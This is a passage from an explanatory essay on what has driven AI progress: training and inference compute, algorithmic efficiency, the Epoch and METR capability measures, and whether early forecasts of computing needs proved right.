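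Google researchers posted the transformer paper on 12 June 2017, the day he sent his update. His general claim, that researchers would find good algorithms once they had fast enough hardware, was right for reasons he didn't foresee. The most important algorithm already existed, and faster hardware let researchers discover how much it could do.

### Computation after training

OpenAI's 2018 curve measured only training computation. Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this inference-time scaling as a source of progress separate from larger training runs and datasets.

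A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A 200-token answer takes 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 50 times as much. A system can also use more compute by making many attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 succeeds 88% of the time. Extra attempts help much less when nobody can recognise the right answer. They help most when software can check the answers, which is one reason progress was so fast in programming and mathematics.

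*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers train small models for much longer to reduce the cost of running them. By the corrected formula, a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla's loss after 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more computation, but running it would take half as much per token, so the saving would exceed the extra training computation after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. The smaller model would look like a step backwards by parameter count, which Turchin used to judge models.

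### Ability measured over time

By 2026, two measures tracked ability over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models and tests on one scale. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and s sets how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

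METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
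| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

The values for Epoch AI's capability index come from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the task-completion time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (both 2026). The index rose about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1 and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023.

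Both measures have serious limits. The index has no natural zero, so a score of 167 doesn't mean 11% more ability than 150, and it covers only abilities that tests can score. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear instructions, and systems fail half their attempts at tasks of the stated length. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its method, lowering recent horizons by up to 20%, so GPT-5's figure may be somewhat high. Neither measure shows how well a system would do a whole job, which involves unclear goals and working with colleagues.

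### Hardware, spending and algorithms

More computation was only part of the reason language models improved. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied 231 models from 2012–2023, using a modified Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

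Better algorithms were worth an estimated 22,000-fold rise in computation between 2014 and 2023, while actual computation rose about a million-fold. Dividing that million-fold rise by the improvement in price-performance shows how much of it came from larger budgets rather than better chips. If price-performance doubled every 1.7 to 2.46 years, a dollar bought 13 to 39 times as much computation after nine years.

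| Source of growth, 2014–2023 | Factor | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 13–39 | 11–15% |
| More spending, longer runs, better utilisation | 26,000–79,000 | 43–47% |
| Better algorithms and data | 22,000 | 42% |

The algorithm figure is very uncertain. Over nine years, its confidence interval runs from a factor of about 190 to one of about 17 million. A second method estimates how much computation, data and algorithms each lowered the loss of particular models. It attributes 60–95% of the improvement to computation and data, and 5–40% to algorithms. The 22,000-fold saving is inferred rather than directly observed, and the method behind it can't separate better algorithms from better data. That method also excludes improvements made after the initial training.

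Dividing progress between compute and algorithms may be misleading, because some algorithms help only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments in which the innovations together reduced the compute needed by less than eightfold for models as weak as a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP. At the computing budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured savings on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from following Hoffmann and his co-authors instead of Kaplan and his. If that is right, much of the algorithmic progress would have been almost no use without large clusters, which would themselves have achieved much less without the transformer. Ho and his co-authors attribute only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, but their main estimate treats its effect as a single improvement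 in loss that doesn't grow with scale.

Estimates for recent years vary just as much:

| Estimate | What improved | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) |
| Tadepalli's main source | Computation to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold |
| Tadepalli's pooled figure | Four estimates combined | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) |

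*From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a higher central estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year. Training compute for the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms contributed more than computation if the sixfold estimate is right, but less if the rate was 2.5-fold. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software produced 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, with a range of 31–71%, and computation produced the rest.

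Tadepalli modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate with no additional chips or people. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, though he warns that this share is not a probability. The rate of efficiency progress was a larger source of uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. If such an acceleration is possible, forecasts based on hardware curves could badly underestimate future progress.

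### How far the early forecasters were right

There is a strong case that the early forecasters were right about the main point, that AI needed much more computing power. By the 6 FLOP rule, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Training it on the two gaming cards used for AlexNet would have taken nearly 10,000 years, and no known algorithm would have made up the difference. Sutskever wrote that "no amount of cleverness" would produce AGI on computers that were too slow, and he was broadly right about the abilities that AI systems have gained since then. The scaling laws also gave laboratories a reason to pay for larger runs before anyone knew exactly what the models could do.

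Hardware curves for a fixed budget missed most of the increase in computation. With a 2014 budget, better chips would have supplied only 13 to 39 times as much computation by 2023, whereas the actual rise was a million-fold. By Kaplan and his co-authors' formula, the smaller increase would lower the loss by 12–17%, and the actual one would halve it. Sutskever and Brockman overestimated the growth in computation. None of the early forecasters could predict which abilities a given amount of computation would produce, and even with scaling laws nobody can do that reliably.

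The forecasters were right to watch computation, but it would be unfair to credit the projections of chip speed with predicting the AI of 2026. Getting the decade roughly right also required a good guess about spending and some luck with algorithms.

Garfinkel had warned that rapid growth in computation meant poor returns, and that progress would disappoint when the growth slowed. Growth in computation did slow, from about 11.5-fold a year to about fivefold. If progress depends on the logarithm of computation, as his argument assumed, and algorithms added a steady 2.5-fold a year, progress should have slowed by about a quarter. Instead, METR's time horizons began to double faster and Epoch's index rose more steeply. Exam results also beat expectations. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 63.4% in June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that score in March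 2022.

Faster algorithmic progress, inference-time computation and the choice of measure could each explain this. Measured by loss, returns look as poor as Garfinkel feared, and his comparison with drug research fits, because each tenfold rise in computation brings a smaller absolute improvement. Measured by time horizons, returns look excellent and the comparison fails, because horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, while training compute has grown fivefold a year.

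His prediction has failed so far, although the evidence against it came only later, from scaling laws and the models. If spending on computation slows before 2030, the prediction will be tested harder than it has been yet.
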